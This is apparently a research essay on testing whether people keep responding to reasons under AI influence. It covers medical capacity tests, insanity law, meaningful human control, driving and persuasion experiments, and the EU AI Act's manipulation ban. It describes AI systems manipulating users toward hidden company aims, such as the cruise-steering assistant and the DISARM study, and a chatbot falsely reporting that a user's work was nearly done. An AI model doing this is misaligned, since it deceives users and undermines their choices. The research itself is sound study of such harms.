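Raters agree well when they score the same interview. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 1997 study found 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Agreement was probably lowest for appreciation because the rater has to decide whether a patient's doubt about her diagnosis is reasonable. She may doubt it because she thinks the scan was swapped, or because the same hospital misdiagnosed her last year.

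Unaided judgement can be much less reliable. In another 1997 study, Daniel Marson and colleagues asked five physicians whether people with mild Alzheimer's disease were able to consent to treatment. The physicians agreed only 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. In a 2005 study by Ruth Cairns and colleagues, two interviewers used the MacArthur questions with 55 psychiatric inpatients. Their separate verdicts on capacity agreed closely, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies involved different kinds of patients, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who plans to interview users about their reasons should set the questions and scoring rules first.

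The instrument has no pass mark, and its designers advise against adding up its four scores. Suppose one patient scores 6 for understanding, 1 for appreciation, 6 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice, and another scores 4, 4, 5 and 2. Both total 15 out of 20, but the first is convinced that she isn't ill, which may be enough to invalidate her refusal, while the second is only slightly vague about the details. Many clinicians also set a higher standard for refusing a life-saving operation than for refusing a sleeping pill. A test of AI influence should likewise report receptivity and reactivity separately, and set a stricter threshold for taking out a mortgage than for buying an eBook.

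The interview doesn't test reactivity, because the interviewer hears one choice and the reasons for it but never changes the facts to see whether the choice changes. In 2003 Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart used the interview with ten young patients who had anorexia. Most did well, though some explained that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. They understood the danger and could argue consistently from values that may have come from the illness.

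If an assistant flattered a shopper into buying an air purifier, she would probably do well too. She knows the price, accepts that she is spending her own money and can say why she wants the machine. Even a deceived shopper might pass, because the interviewer starts by giving her accurate information.

### The policeman at the elbow

Criminal courts have tried to test reactivity directly. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, insanity excuses a person who didn't know what he was doing or didn't know it was wrong. In the terms used here, the rules cover only receptivity. Some American courts therefore added a defence of "irresistible impulse" for people who knew that an act was wrong but couldn't stop themselves. To test whether an impulse was irresistible, lawyers asked whether the accused would have done the same thing with a policeman at his elbow. US military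 courts were using this question in the 1950s.

The policeman gives the accused an extremely strong reason not to act, because he makes arrest almost certain. The accused counts as out of control if he would have gone ahead anyway, and as in control if he would have stopped, no matter how hard it would have been for him to stop for a weaker reason. Fischer and Ravizza's test is lenient in the same way. The agoraphobic Fred passes it because he would leave the house in a fire.

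Suppose one man who gambles on his phone stops after losing $50, and another stops only when his account is empty. Both would stop if gambling were a crime and a policeman sat down beside them, so asking whether they would stop in that case doesn't distinguish them. A tester would learn much more by trying a series of weaker reasons, such as a $50 loss, a $500 loss and an overdue electricity bill, and noting which one first makes each man stop.

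The question can also go wrong in the other direction. A protester who smashes a window in front of an officer because she wants to be arrested is in full control. A man with a compulsion to start fires may be able to wait until the officer has gone, which shows that he can postpone the act but not that he can give it up.

Lawmakers first responded by no longer requiring a total loss of control. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 excused someone who, because of a mental disease, lacked "substantial capacity" to keep his conduct within the law. Most federal courts adopted a version of this. In 1982 a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity, and the verdict caused an outcry. The American Psychiatric Association argued that psychiatrists could say more about whether a defendant had understood his act than about whether he could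 have controlled it. It said the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person didn't resist was probably "no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". In 1984 Congress removed the control test from federal law. Several states did the same, though others still have one.

The policeman question was fairly clear but covered almost nobody. Its successor could cover more people, but experts disagreed about where to draw the line. Part of the trouble is that a court has only one crime to look at and can't rerun it with an officer in the room. An experimenter can offer the same purchase to hundreds of people and vary the reasons against it, so she can measure partial loss of control much better than a court can.

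### Does the machine respond to people's reasons?

Engineers have used the theory differently. According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called for rules on autonomous weapons. The phrase was popular but vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of it by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, replacing the mechanism that produces a person's choice with the machine.

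Their theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do and what its effects mean morally, so that responsibility for its behaviour can be traced back to that person. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to changes in temperature but not in humidity. Likewise, someone who accepts a new job only when the salary is higher is tracking money, even if he gives the interviewer a different reason.

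Tracking is hard to measure until somebody says which reasons the system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted these reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are close to it, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, such as her plan to get home safely or her respect for traffic law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio connected both kinds to the levels of an established theory of driving. Later researchers could then check a car's behaviour against moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, which range from obeying the rules to turning the wheel. A car can respond to some of these reasons and not others, for example by braking and merging exactly as its driver would like but rushing home when she would rather arrive late than take risks.

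In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) show how easily a tester could miss a failure of the second kind. In their example, an AI agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students, whom she feels a strong duty to supervise. Someone who reviewed the decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong.

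### What did the driving studies measure?

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for tracking in interviews with 99 people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for passages in which a driver mentioned both a task, such as braking, and a feeling of safety or trust, then coded whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. These are the totals across four driving tasks.

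| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers reported feeling unsafe, they described a car that hadn't tracked their reasons. But about a quarter of the reports of feeling safe also described such a car. One man felt very safe because he nearly always kept his foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly. Another thought the car was a better driver than he was. The study has no independent record of what the cars did, so it relies on the drivers' accounts both for how safe they felt and for whether the car tracked their reasons.

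In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded both the behaviour and the perceptions of 24 people, mostly students and researchers, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car drove at a fixed speed along a country road and steered itself past slower traffic. In every automated trial, it also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and the driver had to intervene.

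Each participant drove four trials in each of two modes. In shared control, driver and car could both turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the car gave up the wheel when the driver pushed hard enough and gradually took it back when she stopped. The measurements included reaction time, how hard the driver and the car pushed against each other, and how close the car came to the motorcyclist. After every trial, the driver rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that she had sufficient control, that the car understood her intentions and that she felt responsible.

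Drivers reacted faster in shared control, needed less force and kept a larger safety margin. But the drivers' ratings had little to do with their behaviour. The researchers predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the car pushed against each other more. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control. The small sample may have hidden some real links, but the result is still a good reason not to use a feeling of control as a measure of control.

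The one link the researchers confirmed is also less reassuring than it seems, because the car didn't understand its drivers. It followed a route recorded in advance and did not adapt to the person in the car. Drivers felt understood when the route happened to suit them. An assistant could presumably produce the same feeling by agreeing with its users.

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, tested tracking without relying on people's reports of how it felt. They gave three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a picture and description of a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal, and asked what the car should do. Most experts recommend overtaking if the road is clear. Without further guidance, all three chose to stay behind every time. When the researchers added a list of 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, the largest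 model chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also told to reason step by step. The smallest model still never chose to overtake with only the list.

They then added an oncoming car and tested the largest model 30 times on every combination of five factors. They used a statistical model of the results to estimate the chance of overtaking if only one factor changed.

| Change in the situation | Chance of overtaking |
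|---|---|
| None (oncoming car 1.7 seconds away) | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds stuck behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Model told to explain itself in a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded sensibly to the gap in the traffic but did not respond to how long a car had been following the cyclist. To the researchers' surprise, it became more cautious when the passenger was in a hurry. The last row is the most worrying, because the length of an explanation is no reason for or against overtaking a cyclist, yet asking for a short one almost eliminated overtaking. A tester who had never varied the requested length could have mistaken its effect for a response to reasons.

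The design has two weaknesses that a test on people should avoid. The researchers picked the model and prompt that agreed with the experts most often, so it's unsurprising that reasons moved this model towards the experts' answer. They also supplied all 13 kinds of reason at once, which makes it impossible to tell which ones changed the model's answers. Testing each kind of reason separately takes longer but gives an interpretable score.

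An older measure in this field does not involve reasons. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcomes of a partly automated system. In their analysis of autonomous weapons, the human share was often low even when the person had major tasks. The measure is useful for tracing because it can identify an operator who would take the blame despite having little influence. But, as with empowerment, someone who acts at random can score highly.

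### Is tracking the right condition?

Wood argues that a person can have meaningful control over a system that doesn't track her moral reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat did not respond to a moral reason to keep the room warm. But Wood thinks that it was under his control throughout and that he is at fault for not thinking of his colleague.

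Wood makes the same case for weapons that no one can recall after launch. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. He argues that its users can still control it by sending it only to places where they expect no bulldozers, or by launching it at night when farmers and builders are at home. This works only if the people who set the limits respond to reasons themselves, and Wood assumes that they act in good faith. His argument therefore moves the need for responsiveness from the machine to its user, which makes it more important to know whether the user's judgement is intact.

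Others accept tracking but disagree about which reasons the system should track. Suppose a driver is late for work and wants her car to squeeze past a cyclist. A car that tracks her motivating reasons would squeeze past, while one that tracks normative reasons would hold back, because the cyclist might get hurt. Herman Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons, but he also sees a difficulty. If the cyclist's safety is a reason for everybody, then a car that responds to it isn't responding to this driver's reasons in particular, and tracking no longer explains why she should be responsible for what the car does.

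Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles make reasons their own. The head of the research group has a duty to supervise her students because she is their supervisor, even if everyone has some reason to care about education. An agent that responds to this duty is responding to her reasons. They accept that this answer applies only where someone has such a role. It would help with a doctor or a manager, but much less with a man who talks to a companion app, because no role determines what he has reason to want from it.

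The scores here therefore also depend on which kind of reasons the test uses. An assistant that gave people whatever they asked for would score perfectly on tracking their motivating reasons, but not necessarily on tracking their normative reasons.

A system may also leave out some people's reasons. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that control over medical AI depends partly on whether people are treated fairly as sources of knowledge. For example, a diagnostic system with no place to record the kind of pain a patient describes can't respond to that pain, even if it responds well to everything else.

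### A system that shapes the reasons it tracks

Fischer and Ravizza asked whether a person responds to reasons. Meaningful human control instead requires a machine to respond to people's reasons, which it could do perfectly while also changing those reasons.

Suppose Helen plans her holidays with an AI assistant run by a company that earns more from cruises than from walking trips. In January she wants mountains and solitude, and the assistant finds her a hut in the Alps. Over the following months, it mentions blisters whenever she talks about walking and shows her photographs of quiet decks at sunset. By December she wants a cruise, and it finds her an excellent one. A tester who checked the assistant each month would find that it followed her current wishes and changed its suggestions as soon as she changed her mind, so it would pass the tracking condition all year. It could also pass the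 tracing condition, because the company's engineers understand exactly how it works.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) comes closest to this objection in its discussion of artists who use generative AI. The tracking condition works best if people have their reasons before they use the machine, but artists often discover what they want by reacting to what it produces. If a system learns that someone used to like blue, it will offer her more blue. She will accept some of it, and the system will take that as further evidence that she likes blue. Cao calls this a preference-locking loop. The system's defaults gradually narrow her taste even though it responds to her every input.

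Changing one's mind is part of making anything, so freezing people's reasons at the start would not solve the problem. Cao instead proposes four conditions. The artist's reasons must be able to develop as she works. She must be able to evaluate the changes and accept or reject them. Her new reasons must affect the work, not just explain it afterwards. And she must be able to turn down the system's direction and start one it never offered.

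A tester could check the last condition fairly easily. Helen could tell the assistant in June that she is tired of hearing about cruises, and the tester could count the cruises among its next 20 suggestions. It would be harder to check whether she had evaluated the change in her own wishes. Cao offers artists questions for this purpose, adapted from those investors ask company founders, such as what the AI produced that changed their minds and what they would reject even if it looked impressive. Helen might reasonably answer that the photographs showed her how restful a ship can be, but she would give that answer whether the assistant had informed her or worn her down.

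To tell the difference, the tester has to test Helen herself. He could keep the assistant's messages the same, tell her that the cruise stops at six crowded ports and that a quiet mountain hut is free the same week, and see whether she still books the cruise. If solitude would have decided her choice in January but makes no difference to it in December, he should find out why, even though the assistant has done everything she asked.

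## What do experiments show about people's responsiveness under AI influence?

Most experiments on AI influence measure how far a person's opinion moves during a conversation. They don't change the reasons to see whether the opinion changes with them, so they could not show whether Helen had kept control of her holiday plans.

Suppose a chatbot tells a shopkeeper that trade grew in five streets similar to one her council wants to close to cars, and her support for the plan rises from 20 to 70 out of 100. If she would drop back to 20 on learning that the figures were wrong, her new opinion depends on the evidence and she has lost nothing. If she would stay at 70 whatever she learned, she has stopped responding to reasons on this subject. Her support rises by 50 points in both cases, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether she still responds to reasons. An unchanged opinion doesn't show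 this either, because a chatbot could leave her support at 20 while teaching her to ignore anything the plan's supporters say.

### How far can a conversation move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

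| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness.

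This could be a response to reasons, since each extra claim might add some weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. But listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves, and the data can't separate these explanations.

One finding does bear on receptivity. People have a strong reason to discount what a persuader says if it is making things up, yet the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random.

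Earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK add to the worry. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the most persuasive arguments were dense with facts and evidence, but denser arguments tended to be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model.

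Hackenburg and colleagues also studied how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Reactivity concerns choices like this one, but the experiment didn't measure it because the researchers didn't check whether donors would have kept their money if they had learned that the charity was wasting it.

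Comparisons of shifts can also mislead if one persuader gets more time. In part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds, while others could chat with an AI for up to 500 seconds. The chat could produce a larger shift just because people heard more arguments.

The shifts also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

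Even a large difference between two shifts in opinion is weak evidence about control. Suppose a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for two months and moved them by 2 points on average, while a single open conversation moved other people by 15. The open conversation needn't have done more damage, since it may have offered more good arguments. The small average also wouldn't rule out harm to a few people, because a tenth of the users could have moved by 20 points while the rest didn't move. Neither figure would measure receptivity or reactivity, because neither would show which facts could have changed anyone's mind.

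### Do people move when the evidence is missing?

Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to testing responsiveness. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. The believers might have responded to the evidence, but they might also have deferred to a machine they considered neutral or warmed to a patient listener.

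In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time. Their first study had 1,290 participants, whose initial confidence in their theory averaged about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Usual dialogue, with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
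| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a detectable difference, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more. In a second study with 903 people, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, a full dialogue by 14.6, and a chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, by 1.4.

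This is good evidence of receptivity in people whom many psychologists had considered nearly immune to counterevidence. They changed their minds much more when the AI gave them evidence than when it didn't. But the AI without evidence also told more stories and appealed more to empathy, which may have put some people off. The remaining fall of 3.8 points could be partly deference, since this AI still told people that their theory was false.

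Deference to a machine can't explain most of the effect. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even those with fairly low trust changed theirs by 10.7 points more than people who had discussed something unrelated. A separate experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also reduced these beliefs when participants thought the AI was human.

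Researchers can learn little from belief ratings about reactivity, which is whether people act on the reasons they recognise. A man who stops believing that vaccines contain microchips has recognised a reason to get vaccinated, but a researcher would have to check whether he books an appointment to see if he acts on it.

### What if the evidence is false?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. When the standard version of GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and its arguments against lowered belief by 12.9. About 23 percent of its checkable claims in favour of the theories were false.

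The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. People were therefore sensitive to the quality of the evidence, at least indirectly, since worse theories are harder to support with true facts. But the increase in belief was also smaller partly because, in about 15 percent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect, partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

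A participant who accepted the invented evidence reasoned sensibly from a falsehood, as did the buyer who believed the lie about the air purifier. Participants even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them.

A second AI conversation then corrected the false claims. In the study with the standard model, belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. The participants could evidently still change their minds, but they may have been responding to the reasons they were given or just believing whichever AI they had talked to last. Adding a group that received a poorly argued correction would help to separate these explanations.

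In the last of the four studies, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points when they promoted a theory, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Arguments against the theories lowered that share by 24 points. This pattern may be sensible, because a public claim calls for better evidence than a private suspicion. The posts were an exercise, so people might behave differently on a real account.

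### Wrong answers that people could have checked

Few of these participants could have checked the AI's claims during the conversation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers people can check for themselves. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

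In the first study, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. About a third worked alone. The others could consult an AI assistant, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that were correct | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
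| Share who followed the advice when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The last figure overstates the assistant's influence. More than half of the answers were wrong even without an assistant, so many people who followed the bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure. If the bad advice affected only the 53 percent of cases in which people consulted the assistant, it reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 such cases (14.3 divided by 0.53).

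This is a loss of receptivity, because the puzzle contains the reason to reject the wrong answer, and some people who would have noticed that reason on their own missed it when they used the assistant. People were also more confident with the assistant, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

In a later study with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, while the rest rejected 20 percent. Many people therefore seem able to catch such errors but don't usually look for them. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, the study can't show whether they checked the answers more carefully or learned that the assistant was unreliable.

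Someone who doesn't know an answer has a good reason to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit they don't know when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and accuracy earns them money.

Experiments on purchases can test whether people respond to reasons by varying the price. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), an earlier study that didn't involve AI, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested deceptive interface designs, such as screens that hide information or make refusing tedious. In their first experiment, mild versions more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive versions almost quadrupled it. When a site used these designs, raising the price made no real difference to how many people accepted.

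This experiment bears directly on reactivity, because the researchers strengthened a reason against a choice by raising the price, then observed what people chose. It shows a loss of reactivity only if the price mattered to people who saw a neutral screen. Some people may also have overlooked the price, which would be a failure of receptivity, or thought even the higher price was reasonable.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

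In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI designed to manipulate them in pursuit of a hidden, harmful objective. Some participants saw warnings that flagged manipulative messages, named the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained which hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the AI's objective than those of participants who saw no warnings.

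Many people hadn't recognised unaided that their adviser had a hidden aim, but people could evidently respond to that fact once told, so information can repair this failure of receptivity. When the researchers interviewed people while designing the interface, one described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

The warnings may also have worked by making people distrust everything the assistant told them. Both groups talked to the manipulative assistant, so the comparison doesn't show whether warned people would still have accepted good advice. A researcher could test this by attaching the same warnings to an honest assistant. The 78 percent figure refers to beliefs, not decisions. For decisions, Smith and colleagues cite work by Sabour and colleagues, in which AI agents given hidden objectives, but no instructions about which tactics to use, steered people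 towards harmful financial and emotional choices.

### Trusting the adviser or weighing the evidence

Following advice without checking it is often sensible. Suppose Priya gets 60 percent of two-option questions about plant diseases right, her assistant gets 90 percent right, and their errors are independent. The assistant will be right and Priya wrong on 36 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse will happen on 6 percent (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, the assistant is right 36 times out of 42, or 86 percent of the time. If Priya follows it without reading its explanation, she is responding well to a reason, which is the assistant's record.

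Whether she should defer to the assistant also depends on how often she is right herself. If she were right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation would give the assistant only a 32 percent chance of being right when they disagreed, so she should usually keep her own answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice an assistant's record. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice from an AI on five of them. The AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always contradicted a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Some talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line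 hint stating its answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When the students received feedback, they took the AI's record into account. Without feedback, they trusted an AI that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right, and the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

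Many of the 67 percent who gave up a correct answer had good reason to trust the AI over their own confidence. By design, two of their first four answers had been wrong, although they had been confident of all four, and the AI had been right every time. But the AI's record can't be the whole explanation, because the one-line hint came from an AI with the same record and persuaded only 25 percent. Most of the difference presumably came from the AI's arguments for a false answer.

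People outside the laboratory rarely get such quick feedback, and may not leave an unreliable assistant even when they do. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people who used chatbots every day. One of them, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life. Continuing to use it may be a reasonable response to its usefulness, but doesn't show that she would check its next promise.

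An experiment has to vary both the AI's record and the evidence to separate people's sensitivity to one from their sensitivity to the other. Jones and colleagues did something close to this in their first two experiments, where the AI's last answer could be true or false regardless of its record. On questions people were unsure about, false answers persuaded them about as often as true ones. On the first question, which was drawn from the ones they had felt surest about, true answers persuaded 84 percent of the people who had disagreed, and false answers persuaded 57 percent. People seem to weigh arguments better when they know something about the subject. But the truth of an answer is only a rough stand-in for the evidence people see, because the AI may argue poorly for a true answer or well for a false one.

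A cleaner design would control the evidence directly. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two savings accounts. The researcher first shows each saver the results of ten earlier recommendations, with either nine or five successes, assigned at random. Then every saver gets the same recommendation in the same words, with the terms of both accounts below it. The terms support the advice for a random half of the savers, while for the other half the recommended account has an annual fee that cancels out all the interest. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

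| Share who follow the advice | Terms support it | Fee cancels the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten earlier recommendations were good | 92% | 84% |
| Five of ten were good | 60% | 52% |

The savers were much more sensitive to the record (32 points, reading down a column) than to the evidence (8 points, reading across a row). If the researcher had varied only the record, they would have seemed very careful, even though most of them would take an account that earns them nothing.

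How much savers should defer to the assistant depends on how hard the evidence is to judge. A clearly visible fee is sufficient reason to refuse, even if the assistant has an excellent record. If the problem were in a clause that only a lawyer would understand, following the assistant with the better record would be reasonable, and the same 84 percent would be weak evidence of lost control. The researcher should therefore include both kinds of problem and check whether savers who miss the fee can find it when asked to look.

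An assistant's good record is a reason to trust it only while the conditions that produced that record last. The researcher could tell some savers that the assistant has just started earning a commission on one of the accounts. If they follow its advice as readily as before, they are relying on its record out of habit, despite having learned that the record may no longer be a good guide.

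## What do current rules and AI evaluations check?

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems because of how they affect people's decisions, and part of the ban comes close to describing a loss of reasons-responsiveness. Point (a) of Article 5 covers manipulation and deception, and point (b) covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations.

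### What does the EU ban?

Suppose the assistant in a broker's app talks Tomas into moving his savings of €30,000 into a single cryptocurrency. Point (a) applies only if the assistant used a prohibited kind of technique, the technique materially distorted his behaviour by impairing his ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, discuss each element. They aren't binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

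The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, and a deceptive one might be a synthetic voice that imitates a relative. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. No human has to intend this, despite the word "purposefully". A system may have picked up the technique from its training data or because it earned better ratings. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions, and a chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually don't count as deception.

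The ban also protects people who notice the attempt but can't resist it. On this point, the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence.

Tomas must also have made a decision that he would not otherwise have made. This comparison with a baseline can't identify manipulation by itself, because an accurate news report might also have changed his decision. The Act therefore also requires that the technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, this means a substantial reduction in his ability to decide in an informed and autonomous way. To be informed, he needs to know and understand his options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting him.

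This element is the closest to a responsiveness test, though it fits receptivity better than reactivity. If the assistant hid the risk of losing everything, Tomas couldn't make an informed decision. If it told him the risk and then flattered him until he no longer cared, he would know the risk and still fail to act on it. The references to autonomy and to influence that people can't resist suggest that the ban protects him here too, but a regulator would have to work out how to prove it.

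Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a definition of an informed decision while the Act was still a draft. It required comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last condition makes the definition circular if it is used to decide what counts as manipulation. They also wanted the Act's ban on manipulation to cover distorted preferences as well as distorted behaviour, since a system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. The final text refers only to behaviour. A regulator would therefore find it hard to act against a careers assistant that spent a year weakening a woman's attachment to her choir, at least until she changed her behaviour, for example by giving up her Saturdays.

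The last element is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing €30,000 would probably qualify, but wasting $250 on an air purifier probably wouldn't, even if flattery had made the buyer ignore every reason against it. A companion chatbot does little harm by delaying one goodbye by a minute, but the Commission also counts cumulative effects and says that emotional dependence on a companion app could lead to serious harm.

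Point (b) has no requirement about informed decisions, because the Commission considers that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make them. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, since anyone can be lonely. If an app exploits someone's loneliness, a regulator would have to use point (a).

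### How much would a regulator have to prove?

A regulator has to show that the technique is likely to distort people's behaviour, given the circumstances and the available science. It doesn't have to show that the distortion was intended or has already happened. In one of the European Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban would cover this chatbot if some users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, even if its provider meant only to keep people healthy.

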